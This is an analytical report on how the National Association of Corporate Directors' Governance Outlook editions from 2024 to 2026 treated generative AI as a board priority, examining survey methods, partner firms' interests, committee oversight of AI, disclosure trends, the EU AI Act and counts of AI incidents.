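# How NACD's Governance Outlook reports treat generative AI as a board priority

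## What the Governance Outlook is and how it is made

The Governance Outlook is an annual report on the business and governance issues that company directors can expect in the year ahead. The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), a US membership organization, publishes it each December for the following year, so the 2024 edition appeared in December 2023. Each edition combines a survey of directors with articles by NACD staff and outside firms. The 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions, all prepared after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, record what directors expected from AI each year and what advice they received about it. Much of that advice concerns generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content.

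### NACD and its members

NACD has existed since 1977. It takes members from public, private, family-owned and nonprofit boards, and a whole board can join for $14,500 a year, according to *Your Board Governs as One. Now It Can Grow as One*, NACD's page for prospective members. NACD counts over 24,000 individual members, more than 1,750 boards and over 20 regional chapters. It says in its 2026 media and sponsorship kit that its members represent 94 percent of the Fortune 1000, the largest US companies by revenue.

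Besides publishing research, NACD trains and certifies directors and runs a large annual conference. It is a nonprofit funded mainly by what it sells. ProPublica's *National Association Of Corporate Directors*, a page of figures from NACD's tax filings, lists its 2024 revenue as $47.0 million, with 96.9 percent from program services (income from its own activities) and nothing from donations. NACD has no regulatory power, so boards can ignore its advice without penalty.

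### What a board does

A company's board of directors oversees the company and its management, meaning the chief executive and other executives who run it day to day. The board approves the strategy, monitors the main risks, and chooses and replaces the chief executive. Ted Sikora, who manages NACD's surveys, described the board's duties as those of "overseer and sounding board" (Sikora (2023), in *Director Perspective*).

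The boundary between board and management is hard to hold in practice. In an NACD (2023) survey of public company directors, about a third of the 203 respondents picked an unclear division of roles as a barrier to a good relationship between the two. In *Boards Shift Their Focus to Execution*, van der Oord and Sikora (2025) urged boards to follow the execution of strategy more closely, but added that many would have to work out how to do so without becoming too involved in operations.

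Boards delegate some of their work to committees. The audit committee oversees financial reporting, the auditors and internal controls (the checks that keep a company's accounts and operations reliable), and it often takes on new kinds of risk, such as cybersecurity. In NACD's 2023 public company survey, 44 percent of respondents said their audit committee did most of the board's work on cybersecurity, and 38 percent said the full board did. Nearly all of the boards had an audit committee, but only 12 percent had a technology committee.

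Under this division of labor, management decides which AI systems the company builds or buys and sets up its AI governance, meaning the policies, processes and assigned responsibilities that control how the company uses AI. The board checks whether those arrangements exist and work. It also agrees with management on a risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk the company will take in pursuit of its goals. Investors learn about all this mainly through disclosure, meaning what the company tells them in its filings, including how its board oversees AI.

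### How NACD builds an edition

The series is several years older than ChatGPT. NACD's *2022 Governance Outlook* (2023) was the fifth edition, and the layout has changed little since. The report opens with an article on the survey NACD runs each autumn, followed by articles from its partners, which are outside firms and bodies. Some editions also include more articles by NACD. *Corporate Directors Cite Top Concerns For 2025* (2024), NACD's press release for the 2025 edition, mentions one that drew on conversations with equity investors.

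| Edition | Survey in the field | People who answered | Outside contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Oct. 25–Nov. 10, 2022 | 312 | Broadridge, Deloitte, FGS Global, Woodruff Sawyer, WTW |
| 2024 | Autumn 2023 | Up to 515 | Deloitte, FGS Global, Latino Corporate Directors Association, Protiviti, Risilience, Sidley Austin |
| 2025 | Oct. 21–Nov. 14, 2024 | 251 | Aon, Amazon Web Services, Center for Audit Quality, Deloitte, FGS Global, KUNGFU.AI |
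| 2026 | Late Oct.–early Nov. 2025 | 276 to 366, by question | Center for Audit Quality, Deloitte, FGS Global, RSM |

AI is one of many subjects in these editions. In NACD's *2024 Governance Outlook* (2023), one of the six partner articles is about AI, and the others deal with mergers, climate, Latino directors, shareholder votes and a general list of agenda items. None of the four outside articles in the 2026 edition has AI in its title, though NACD staff wrote an article on emerging technologies.

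Each article in the 2024 edition comes with questions for directors to ask. For example, consultants from FGS Global, a communications firm, suggest that a board considering a merger ask how it would feel about a Wall Street Journal cover feature on the deal. Questions suit directors, who oversee a company without running it, because management has to produce the analysis to answer them. But the questions alone don't give directors a standard for judging the answers.

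The survey articles also contain advice that does not follow from the survey alone. *Directors Should Prepare to Address Five Board Dilemmas in 2025* (van der Oord and Sikora, 2024) draws its five dilemmas from survey results and conversations with members. For example, it reports that 46 percent of respondents found it very or extremely challenging to commit to a long-term growth plan. It then suggests that boards consider ending quarterly earnings guidance, and supports the idea with another organization's figures on how many large companies still give it. The survey result is evidence that directors find this commitment difficult, but the remedy is NACD's judgment, and readers have to assess it separately.

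### The edition before ChatGPT

NACD published the 2023 edition on December 14, 2022. According to the summary in the *2023 Governance Outlook* (2022), NACD's partners wrote about human capital, environmental and social issues, third-party risk, rulemaking by the Securities and Exchange Commission (the US markets regulator), the shareholder voting season, and directors' legal liability, but not about AI.

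The survey article does not mention AI either. Directors were thinking about the economy, with 64 percent naming the threat of recession among their top trends and 59 percent naming the competition for talent. Technology came up mainly as a security problem. Sikora reported that 34 percent of respondents thought their board lacked the capacity and expertise to oversee cybersecurity, compared with 31 percent for geopolitical risk. On climate, 41 percent saw room to improve.

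The 2023 edition has no figure for AI, largely because of timing. The survey closed on November 10, 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. A year later, NACD noted that the survey had been in the field "mere weeks" before the launch. It also explained that AI was not on that year's list of trends and that it introduced the item in a quarterly poll in early 2023. Because NACD did not offer AI as a choice, the missing figure does not show that directors thought AI unimportant. It also means that later editions have no pre-ChatGPT baseline for measuring a rise.

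### The trends question

The figures that NACD and the press quote most often come from a single question. Directors choose up to five trends they expect to have the greatest effect on their company over the next 12 months, and NACD ranks the trends by the share of respondents who chose each. The 2024 edition listed 21 options, including "Other". The published shares add up to about 457 percent, so the average respondent chose about 4.6 options. If directors had spread their choices evenly, each option would have scored about 22 percent, which is a useful baseline for judging any single result.

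Directors who choose a trend indicate only that they expect it to affect their company. A director who thinks AI will transform the company's profits and one who fears that it will ruin the business would both choose it. Choosing a trend also does not imply that the board understands it or is competent to oversee it. In the 2023 edition, for example, about 34 percent of respondents chose changing cybersecurity threats as a top trend, as *Economic Recession Looms as the Top Concern for Corporate Directors* reported, and 34 percent thought their board unable to oversee cybersecurity properly. The percentages match by coincidence, and the two groups need not be the same people.

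Each director can choose only five trends, so when a more urgent one emerges, fewer directors can end up choosing another trend even if none of them has become less concerned about it.

NACD has also changed its wording between years, which makes the results harder to compare. The "threat of economic recession" led the 2024 edition with 50.1 percent, and "shifting economic conditions" led the 2025 edition with 51 percent. A director who expected a boom could reasonably have chosen the later option, so the similar percentages do not necessarily show a steady level of worry. In the 2026 edition, NACD asked about the greatest "performance impact" instead of the greatest "effect", a smaller change that may still have shifted some answers toward financial results.

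### Who answers, and how many

NACD's *Boards Prioritize Strategic Execution, Technology and People Heading into 2026* (2025), the press release for the 2026 edition, describes the report as informed by "an annual survey of more than 24,000 NACD members", but that figure is the size of the membership, not the number of respondents. The trends question in the 2026 edition drew 340 answers, and the other questions for which van der Oord and Sikora give counts drew between 276 and 366. The 2024 edition's trends question drew 515 answers, the most in these four editions, but still equal to only about 2 percent of the membership. Fewer people answered the later questions in that edition, some of which drew around 440 answers.

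Small samples can still be informative, and the margin of error indicates how much. For a share *p* and *n* answers, the 95 percent margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If a third of respondents choose a trend, the margin is about 4 percentage points either way with 515 answers and about 6 with 251. A change between those two surveys would have to reach roughly 7 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. *NACD Survey Uncovers 2025 Board Trends and Areas for Improvement* (Kierzek, 2025) gives AI's share as 30 percent in the 2025 edition, down from 32.8 percent in the 2024 edition, and chance could easily produce a drop of that size.

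This arithmetic assumes a random sample, which NACD does not claim to have. NACD describes its methods most fully for a separate questionnaire, the 2023 public company survey. For that survey, it emailed invitations to directors in its member database, asked each person to answer for one board, and calculated every percentage from the people who answered that question. About 87 percent of the respondents were independent directors, meaning they had no job in management or other close ties to the company. The rest were mostly executives and company lawyers. If NACD recruits for the annual survey the same way, which seems likely, the respondents have selected themselves twice, first by joining NACD and then by replying.

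The survey articles in the 2023, 2024 and 2026 editions give no response rate. For another NACD survey, *Sustainability and the Board* (2023), conducted with the news service WSJ Pro, the organizers reported sending the questionnaire to 50,000 people and receiving 506 responses, or about 1 percent. Low rates are common in surveys of busy people, and they distort results most when those who reply differ from those who don't. Directors who pay for training and answer a questionnaire about emerging trends may well follow new technology more closely than their colleagues. That would push the figures on AI upward, but nobody has measured by how much.

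The survey results also depend on which companies take part. In the 2023 edition's survey, 24 percent of respondents from the energy sector said it was very important for their board to improve its oversight of climate issues, against 4 percent from the financial sector. A survey with a larger share of financial-sector respondents would show less concern about climate even if no director had changed their mind, and the same could happen with AI. The 2026 survey covers directors of both public and private companies, according to NACD's *2026 Governance Outlook Survey Data*, but the full data is available only to NACD members.

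The survey is therefore decent evidence of what several hundred engaged NACD members expected each autumn. It is much weaker evidence about American directors in general, and weaker still about year-to-year changes of a few points.

### Partners as authors

The partner articles need a different sort of caution, because the firms that write them sell advice on the subjects they cover, and their potential clients are the companies whose directors read the report. These firms also bring expertise that an association's staff may lack. For example, the Sidley Austin lawyers who wrote about contested board elections in the 2024 edition advise companies on such contests.

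Some contributors to the Governance Outlook recommend the kind of help their own firms sell, as two articles in the 2024 edition that are unrelated to AI show. Andrew Coburn of Risilience, which sells software that estimates the financial effect of climate risks, called scenario analysis "an essential tool" for planning around climate change and cited several of his company's reports. The FGS Global consultants told directors that outside advisers, including communications advisers, can fill boards' blind spots in large mergers, which most boards rarely carry out. Both recommendations may be sound, but a firm has little reason to tell directors that they could manage without outside help or safely wait a year.

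Some contributors have nothing to sell but have an interest in the policies they write about. The Latino Corporate Directors Association, which works to increase the number of Latino directors, wrote about that goal. In the 2026 edition, the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, wrote about the future of audit regulation.

NACD's 2026 kit also offers contributors a place in the edition due that December for $12,000. The article runs about 1,500 to 1,800 words, on a subject the contributor chooses with NACD's content team. Contributors to earlier editions may have paid a different amount or nothing. Six articles at that rate would bring in $72,000, a small amount compared with NACD's revenue of $47.0 million, although a partner may also buy other things, such as a $60,000 workshop at the annual conference. The fee probably has more effect on who writes, because a consulting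 firm can treat $12,000 as marketing, while an academic with a skeptical view of the same subject would struggle to justify it.

NACD also has a stake in its own advice. In the 2026 edition, van der Oord and Sikora called director education one of two "vital board processes" for keeping a board capable, and director education is one of NACD's main products.

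## The 2024 edition on AI risk, the audit committee and regulation

The 2024 edition was the first whose annual survey included AI as an answer choice. Most of the directors who replied had tried generative AI, and about half thought it offered their company more opportunity than risk, but few had asked management how it would affect the workforce. Two of the six partner articles gave directors advice about AI. Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm, wrote about AI and the audit committee, and Protiviti, a consulting firm, covered AI briefly in a list of ten topics for board agendas.

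### What directors thought of AI

In NACD's survey, 32.8 percent of the 515 respondents put advances in AI among their top five trends. AI ranked sixth on the chart, although NACD's commentary placed it in the top five. It finished one respondent behind the fifth-placed "increasing pace of technological change" and two ahead of geopolitical volatility, so its exact rank is less informative than its rise from 12th place in the first quarterly poll of 2023.

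The two technology options also overlap. A director thinking about ChatGPT could have chosen AI, technological change or both, so the share who had AI in mind was probably higher than 32.8 percent.

Sixty-six percent of respondents had personally experimented with generative AI. The question allowed only yes or no, so the figure doesn't distinguish directors who had tried it once from those who used it every day. For their own organization, 51 percent saw more opportunity than risk from AI, 36 percent saw about the same amount of each, and 13 percent saw more risk. About half of those who saw more opportunity chose the mildest positive answer, "slightly more opportunity".

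Only 17 percent had asked management how AI could affect recruiting and future workforce needs. NACD thought this might be "a significant oversight", given that 38 percent of respondents had named competition for talent as a top trend. The low figure may partly reflect timing, because a year after ChatGPT's release few management teams would have had a good answer. But asking takes a board little effort, and the question would have given management a reason to start working on an answer.

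### Deloitte's account of the risks

Brian Cassidy, Ryan Hittner and Krista Parsons of Deloitte wrote the edition's only article wholly about AI. They began with evidence that boards had barely started overseeing it, from a 2023 survey by Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance. The survey covered corporate secretaries, the officers who organize a board's meetings and records. Only 13 percent reported a formal framework for overseeing AI, and 36 percent were considering policies and procedures. Forty-four percent said AI had never been on the agenda of their board or any committee, and another 37 percent said their boards or committees discussed it only as the need arose.

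Cassidy and colleagues also reported that 68 percent of respondents didn't know how their company reduced AI risk or didn't answer the question. Because the figure combines both groups, readers can't tell how many secretaries didn't know.

They compared these results with a 2022 Deloitte survey in which 94 percent of respondents called AI critical to their company's short-term success, and suggested that management might know things about AI that boards did not. But Deloitte surveyed people who set AI strategy, approved AI spending or otherwise influenced AI decisions, which weakens the comparison because such people are likely to think AI important. Companies with no AI plans would also have had few such people to survey.

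More boards have since put AI on their agendas. Deloitte's *Governance of AI* surveyed 695 people internationally in January and February 2025, and 31 percent said AI was not on their board's agenda, down 14 points from mid-2024. The 2023 survey had a different mix of respondents, so the fall from its 44 percent is only a rough guide to the pace of change.

Cassidy and colleagues divided the risks of AI into those that companies already knew from other technology and those that were new or larger. Three of their examples concern how people use the tools:

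- Employees may use AI without the knowledge of the company's security staff, and may introduce weaknesses when they use it to write software.
- Employees may feed confidential or protected material into a system, which can expose it to outsiders or lead to output that infringes someone's intellectual property. Ownership of the output may also be unclear.
- Attackers may use generative AI to write code for break-ins or to make fraudulent messages more convincing.

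Later evidence supports the concern about employees. Niemann's *Public disclosures reveal how leading boards are overseeing AI and cybersecurity*, the accounting firm EY's review of company filings, cites a survey of full-time US employees in which 78 percent reported using AI tools in the office. In the same survey, 58 percent admitted giving sensitive company information to large language models, the systems behind tools such as ChatGPT.

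The Deloitte article also lists four weaknesses of generative AI itself. People may be unable to explain or audit how a system reached its output. The system may "hallucinate", producing plausible but false statements. Unrepresentative training data may bias its results. Finally, output may contradict its intended purpose even with safeguards in place, which Deloitte labels "value alignment". AI researchers usually use that term more broadly, for the problem of making a system's goals match human values.

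To manage these risks, Cassidy and colleagues suggested starting with the risk management framework from COSO, a standard-setting group whose guidance many companies already use. They also pointed to the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Yet they had just warned that traditional risk management might cope poorly with generative AI. They seem to think existing methods are a reasonable starting point but will need additions, which they did not specify.

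### Two uses of AI, worked through

The article's examples of AI in use are more concrete. In one, a company uses software to match invoices to payments and classify its expenses. Deloitte expects the software to process a large volume of transactions more cheaply and with high accuracy. The risk is that a badly designed or maintained system makes errors that take a long time to undo.

Suppose a company processes 200,000 invoices a year and its software handles 99.5 percent of them correctly, leaving 1,000 errors. If the errors are small and scattered, staff can fix them as suppliers complain. But if all 1,000 are the same mistake, such as recording repair bills as equipment purchases, the company would spread the cost of those repairs over several years instead of deducting it at once, and would overstate this year's profit. The accuracy rate is the same in both cases, so a board that heard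 only that figure would miss the difference.

Management is responsible for testing samples, looking for patterns in the errors and keeping a way to reverse them. An audit committee can ask who does the testing, what they found and whether they repeat it after each software update. Deloitte suggests that directors ask related questions about which uses of AI affect financial reporting, whether those uses fit the company's risk appetite, and whether the company updates its processes often enough.

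In contract review, generative AI can produce a first draft or spot common errors, which may save money and reduce legal liability, but it may also misapply the law or invent precedent. Lawyers in New York had already cited cases invented by ChatGPT in a 2023 court filing. An average error rate is even less useful here, because one bad clause in a major contract can cost more than hundreds of harmless slips. The audit committee also has no special expertise in contract law, and most contract errors never show up in the accounts in a way it would notice.

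Cassidy and colleagues recognized that the acceptable level of risk varies within a company. A division that often uses new technology with clients may tolerate more risk than the people who prepare the financial statements. They were less balanced about whether to adopt AI. They suggested that if a company is not exploring AI for financial reporting and internal controls, the audit committee might ask why. They did not suggest a similar question for companies that do use AI there, although some of those uses may not be worth the cost.

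### Which committee should oversee AI

Cassidy and colleagues argued for giving AI to the audit committee as a "temporary assignment". The committee already oversees how the company handles risks of all kinds. AI was changing quickly, and governments might pass laws that altered what boards had to oversee, so a permanent choice could be premature. They added that audit committees often take on a new subject and later pass it to another committee.

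The 2024 Governance Outlook favors dividing oversight of AI among committees and the full board, rather than giving all of it to the audit committee. AI in financial reporting fits the audit committee's existing work, but the report suggests that AI's effects on the workforce might belong with the compensation or talent committee, or with the full board. It also advises boards to consider how comfortable the audit committee's members are with technology.

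Most of this argument supports a provisional arrangement but gives little reason to choose the audit committee. A board could equally have all its directors oversee AI for a year and then reconsider. The full board approves strategy, whereas a committee that spends most of its time on accounts and controls may hear about AI mainly as a source of errors. A committee does have more time for detail. Deloitte's suggestion is therefore better suited to a company that mainly uses AI to automate its finances than to one that builds its products around AI.

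A temporary assignment to the audit committee can also last. Cybersecurity was once an emerging risk too, and at Fortune 100 companies it has mostly stayed with that committee. Niemann found that 78 percent of them assigned it there in 2025, about the same share as in the previous three years.

Like other partner firms, Deloitte could gain business from its advice. Audit committees hire and pay outside auditors, and Deloitte is one of the largest audit firms. Cassidy and Hittner also have leading roles in Deloitte's work on trustworthy AI and on assurance for algorithms.

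Views within the audit profession differed, though. A year later, the Center for Audit Quality warned boards about treating the audit committee as a "kitchen sink" for new risks. In *The Future of the Audit Committee*, written for NACD's 2025 edition, Teitelbaum (2024) argued that this works badly when the committee lacks time. She told audit committees that they might need to push back by asking whether a subject needs board-level attention and whether they are the right people to oversee it. She suggested that the nominating and governance committee settle the matter by comparing the charters and calendars of all the committees.

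Her approach seems more useful than a default choice because it starts with who has the time and mandate. Other advice in 2025 also favored spelling out the division of work. *Tuning Corporate Governance for AI Adoption* (Pirchalski and Herndon, 2024), also in the 2025 edition, suggested that directors ask which aspects of AI governance each committee should manage. In a press release on its survey of public company boards, NACD (2025) recommended revising committee charters, clarifying responsibilities and adopting clear metrics.

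### What companies disclose about AI oversight

In *AI in Focus in 2025*, Rizak and Lomax examined the proxy statements that S&P 500 companies send shareholders before votes at annual meetings. Both work for ISS-Corporate, which sells governance data and advice to companies. They found that more than 31 percent of the companies disclosed some board oversight of AI in 2024, an increase of over 84 percent in a year.

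That headline figure depends on a generous definition. A company counted if it described oversight by the board or a committee, if it had an AI ethics board, or if at least one director had AI expertise. Expertise could mean a job or a board seat at a company in AI or a "relevant industry". Just under 14 percent disclosed explicit oversight by the board or a committee, and 2 percent had an ethics board. At least 15 percent of the S&P 500, or about half the companies in the headline figure, must therefore have qualified only through a director's background. (Elsewhere in the same paper, Rizak and Lomax put explicit oversight at 11 percent, which would make the share larger still.)

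Among the companies that said in their filings who oversaw AI in 2024, the full board was the most common choice. In earlier years, audit and risk committees had been the most common. The 2024 edition appeared just before those filings, and there is no sign that Deloitte's suggestion persuaded many of these companies, although few boards would have reorganized within months.

Niemann's figures for the Fortune 100 are newer, and they show a sharp increase in every kind of disclosure that he reported for AI.

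| What companies disclosed | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI as part of the board's oversight of risk | 16% | 48% |
| AI in descriptions of directors' qualifications | 26% | 44% |
| At least one committee responsible for AI | 11% | About 40% |
| AI as a separate risk factor in the annual report | 14% | 36% |

When these companies assigned AI oversight to a committee, they usually chose the audit committee. This doesn't necessarily support Deloitte or contradict Rizak and Lomax, because Niemann counted a smaller group of much larger companies a year later. His 40 percent also covers only assignments to committees, so it leaves out companies whose full board oversees AI. His figures therefore don't show whether the audit committee is a more common choice than the full board.

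The increases also don't necessarily mean that boards changed what they do. Companies choose how much to say about AI oversight, and a board that had discussed AI for years might have described this for the first time in 2025. For example, Niemann reported that most companies that added AI experience to a director's biography in the past year did so for someone already on the board. Some of those directors may have taken courses in the meantime, but for others, probably only the biography changed.

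He also found that companies tend to describe AI oversight in more detail when a technology or governance committee is responsible for it, and that these committees more often have that responsibility written into their charters. A company with a technology committee probably depends more on technology and so has more to say, so the extra detail doesn't necessarily mean better oversight. None of these counts links the choice of committee to fewer AI failures or better returns.

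Shareholder proposals about AI more than quadrupled in 2024, from a small base, according to Rizak and Lomax. In most, shareholders requested reports on AI's effects, but in one they asked a company to write AI oversight into the charter of its audit and compliance committee.

In Deloitte's audit committee report, AI governance is a top-three priority, yet 82 percent of respondents describe their oversight of it as emerging or limited. This suggests that boards have not solved the problem of AI oversight by assigning it to a committee.

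### Protiviti on expertise and retraining

Whichever committee a board chooses, its members have to understand what management tells them. This was the main concern of Jim DeLoach of Protiviti, whose article for the NACD edition covered AI and retraining as one of ten topics. He advised directors to make sure that the board and senior management have enough expertise to review the company's core technology strategy and decide how much to invest. Where appropriate, they could share the risk of a large investment in new technology with partners or through joint ventures.

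DeLoach also argued that the labor market would not supply the skills companies needed, so they would have to retrain existing employees to get the promised value from their investments, and should start planning at once. In a related item, he warned that "technical debt", the accumulation of old systems that are hard to maintain, can stop a company from using new technology however well it trains its people.

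The advice on retraining gave directors a practical reason to ask the question that 83 percent of them had not asked. But DeLoach offered no estimate of the cost and no way to judge when expertise is "sufficient". He also grouped AI with blockchain, quantum computing and the metaverse as sources of disruption, and gave boards little help in deciding which to fund first. Protiviti sells technology consulting, and its parent company, Robert Half, is a staffing firm, so both stood to gain if companies thought they lacked skills.

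Boards seem to have moved in the direction he recommended. Rizak and Lomax found that 20 percent of S&P 500 companies had at least one director with AI expertise in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2022, though they used the broad definition of expertise described above. Demand for such expertise remains high, with 70 percent of respondents in Deloitte's audit committee report naming technology, including AI, as the skill their committee most needed to become more effective.

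### Regulation and the missing EU AI Act

Increased regulation came second in the 2024 edition's survey, with 43 percent of respondents choosing it. In its commentary, NACD attributed this mainly to industry-specific rules, especially in banking, and to climate disclosure. It did not mention AI regulation as a cause.

Cassidy and colleagues addressed AI laws in general terms. They wrote that governments were moving at different speeds and that shareholders, customers and employees wanted different things from companies. They therefore saw an advantage in continuously assessing AI's risks and benefits rather than waiting for legislation or official guidance.

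Events in the US have supported them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had proposed a rule that would have made firms remove conflicts of interest when they used AI and predictive data tools with investors. Under a new chair, it withdrew the proposal in 2025, so a firm that had waited for the final rule would not have got one. Congress had passed no general AI law either. Niemann reported that state legislatures considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and that 136 became law across 40 states. Most concerned deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), but others restricted the use of AI in health care and insurance. Existing law also applies while a company waits, and the SEC has brought cases for "AI-washing", or misleading investors about the use of AI.

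The European Union took a different approach with its AI Act, a single law covering many industries. BDO's *2025 Shareholder Meeting Agenda*, a guide from another accounting firm, called it the most comprehensive AI framework to date. The Act took effect in August 2024 and can apply to US companies that develop or use AI systems in the EU.

The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few and attaches the heaviest duties to "high-risk" uses, which include screening job applicants and judging people's creditworthiness. Under the text adopted in 2024, a company that uses a high-risk system must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor its performance and keep its logs for at least six months. An employer must also tell workers before using such a system on them. Suppliers have more extensive duties.

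These duties take effect in stages. Under the 2024 text, the bans were to apply from February 2025 and most other provisions, including those on hiring and credit, from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that would delay the rules for those high-risk uses until as late as December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. Boards should check later amendments before planning around the original dates.

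Moving deadlines are a good argument for continuous assessment, but a company subject to the Act also has to list its AI systems, work out which ones count as high-risk and assign people to oversee them. Deloitte's first question for audit committees, about current and future uses of AI, would help with the list. A director who asked how AI was changing recruitment might have discovered that the company already had a high-risk system.

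None of the seven articles in the 2024 edition names the Act, partly because it was still a draft when NACD prepared the edition. That does not explain its absence from articles in the 2025 edition, which appeared four months after the Act took effect. The survey article by van der Oord and Sikora does not name it, nor do the articles by Teitelbaum and by Pirchalski and Herndon. Three partner articles on other subjects also omit it: Crosett and Kraemer (2024), *Balancing Innovation, Speed, and Security*; Calagna and Walch (2024), *Thinking about the Unthinkable*, on crisis planning; and FGS Global's *Navigating a New Wave of Reputational Risks*. The survey article in the 2026 edition does not name it either.

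A focus on American companies can't fully explain this, because contributors discussed European law when writing about climate. In the 2024 edition, Andrew Coburn of Risilience named the EU's directive on sustainability reporting and estimated that it would cover about 10,000 non-EU companies. *Climate Change and Corporate Governance* (Zammataro, Barbieri and Hassan, 2024) mentions the same directive in the 2025 edition.

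In that edition, Pirchalski and Herndon wrote that companies might lack incentives to manage AI risk "in the absence of clear regulatory mandates". This was a fair description of many businesses operating only in the US. But for companies using AI to screen job applicants in Germany or France, such a mandate was already law, though most of its requirements had not yet taken effect. Their directors would have had to learn about it from another source.

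## The 2025 edition and its forecasts for AI governance

By December 2024, when NACD released the 2025 edition, most of the directors who answered its survey had tried generative AI, but fewer named it as a top trend than named the economy, regulation, cybersecurity or hiring. Two of the five dilemmas NACD described for boards bear on AI: how hard to push management and whom to recruit as directors. The edition also includes three forecasts for AI governance from KUNGFU.AI, an AI consulting firm, and an article on security and speed from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business.

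### AI's place among the trends

Van der Oord and Sikora reported that 78 percent of respondents had personally experimented with generative AI, up from 66 percent a year earlier, a rise unlikely to be due to chance. Far fewer directors seem to use AI for board work, though. PwC found that 40 percent used it in their oversight role in 2026, up from 35 percent the year before.

Peter Gleason, NACD's president, said in NACD's press release that issues including generative AI would top board agendas throughout 2025. The survey ranking only partly supports him. According to Kierzek, AI came sixth among the trends, at 30 percent, behind shifting economic conditions (51 percent), regulatory requirements (46 percent), cybersecurity threats (41 percent), competition for talent (37 percent) and geopolitical volatility (31 percent). Gleason was describing the issues "that NACD deems most important",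 so he may have been giving the association's view rather than the directors'.

Van der Oord and Sikora attributed the concern about cybersecurity to developments in AI, but their only evidence was directors' comments. About 34 percent of respondents had already chosen cybersecurity in the last survey before ChatGPT, so AI may have added to the concern but didn't create most of it.

### Pressing for speed or protecting trust

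The first dilemma is when a board should restrain management and when it should demand that management take more risk. Van der Oord and Sikora cited, in favor of speed, a survey by the consulting firm Oliver Wyman in which more than 40 percent of chief executives named being left behind by competitors as a top AI risk. They cited, in favor of restraint, the 2024 Edelman Trust Barometer, an opinion survey in which 76 percent of people had at least some trust in technology companies to do what is right, but only 50 percent had any trust in AI.

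Neither figure is enough for a board to decide whether to favor trust or value. Chief executives may fear falling behind even if the faster companies are wasting their money, and people who say in a poll that they distrust AI may still buy products that use it. NACD had already paired trust and value in *Technology Leadership in the Boardroom*, an October 2024 report from its Blue Ribbon Commission, a panel of directors and other experts.

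Van der Oord and Sikora suggested that boards use a risk appetite framework to set the maximum acceptable risk, and also to agree with management on which early warning signals must reach the board and how to measure the progress of new investments.

Suppose a retailer lets a chatbot handle refund requests, and the board accepts wrong answers in up to 2 percent of conversations. The board could treat a weekly error rate above 1 percent as a warning and measure progress by the share of requests settled without staff. Directors would have a reason to press for more progress if errors are rare but the chatbot still settles only a tenth of requests after six months, and a reason to slow the project down if the error rate passes 1 percent, even if the chatbot is saving money.

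The 2025 Governance Outlook also recommended that the full board discuss risk and strategy together. Directors should hear from business unit heads as well as risk, legal and compliance executives, so that they don't hear only about dangers.

Few boards seem to have followed the advice on measurement. In NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), 6 percent of 146 respondents said their board had set metrics for management's reporting on AI.

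### Specialists or general leaders

The other dilemma concerns recruitment. Sixty-seven percent of respondents said their board would be more likely to choose its next director for specific expertise than for general leadership experience. Knowledge of the company's industry was the most popular choice, at 42 percent, while about a quarter of respondents named technology.

Van der Oord and Sikora argued that specialized knowledge can go out of date faster than the judgment people acquire over a career. They added that experienced leaders have handled crises and competing demands, and that one of them may have to step in as interim chief executive. But they also argued that general business instincts may be less reliable when a company's profits and risks depend on technology that changes quickly.

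They also noted that most specialist directors have to be retired from their field to avoid conflicts of interest. This is a particular problem with AI, because an engineer who retired in 2022 would have no working experience of most of the generative AI tools that companies now buy.

NACD preferred to raise the whole board's proficiency through a shared learning plan. If a board did recruit a specialist, it should look for one who could contribute on other subjects too. One survey respondent warned that when a board relies on a few experts, directors who find technology difficult may disengage and leave the decisions to their colleagues. But a director who has taken a short course may follow management's presentation on AI and still miss omissions that a specialist would be more likely to catch. A board that depends heavily on AI probably needs both training and a specialist.

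In their article for KUNGFU.AI, Pirchalski and Herndon also recommended regular AI training for directors. NACD and KUNGFU.AI have a commercial interest in this advice. KUNGFU.AI says on its page *Board AI Leadership* that it developed NACD's first AI governance training, a nine-hour course.

Later surveys suggest that boards do need to know more about AI. In Deloitte's 2025 survey, 66 percent of respondents said their boards didn't know enough about AI, and 40 percent were rethinking board composition because of it. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*, 71 percent of directors named AI as a skill their board needed to strengthen, more than twice the share for any other skill.

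Boards have been slow to act on this by either route:

- **Training:** Only 18 percent of respondents to NACD's 2025 survey of public company boards said their board had set up an AI education plan for directors.
- **Recruitment:** PwC found that 27 percent of directors considered specialized expertise, such as in AI or cybersecurity, very important in their next candidate. Eighty-one percent said the same of fit with the board's culture and ways of working.
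- **Plans:** The Conference Board, a business research and membership group, surveyed 130 executives for a report it released in April 2026. Twenty-one percent said their company planned to add directors with AI or technology expertise, and 26 percent planned to focus on AI education for the board or on AI training.

The Conference Board also found that disclosed AI expertise among S&P 500 directors rose only from 1.5 percent in 2021 to 2.7 percent in 2025. Rizak and Lomax's figure for 2024 is 20 percent because they define expertise broadly.

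### The forecast of more AI incidents

Pirchalski and Herndon's first forecast was that AI incidents would keep increasing. They used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Reported incidents had risen by 26 percent from 2022 to 2023, and partial data pointed to a rise of more than 32 percent in 2024. They expected much the same in 2025.

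AI incidents rose as forecast, but by more than predicted. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of AI data, gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55 percent. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported 148 new database entries from May to July 2026, compared with 108 from November 2025 to January 2026. Some new entries describe older events, so these counts don't show exactly when the incidents happened.

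The counts are a poor measure of how dangerous AI has become. The database relies on news reports, and Daniel Atherton, one of its editors, said the increase partly reflects closer media scrutiny (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). The OECD (2025), which has its own incident monitor, noted that incidents had fallen as a share of all AI news.

Many other incidents never become public. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains that companies are reluctant to document harm from AI because plaintiffs could use the records against them in court. McGregor, who founded the database, had hoped that companies would contribute to it.

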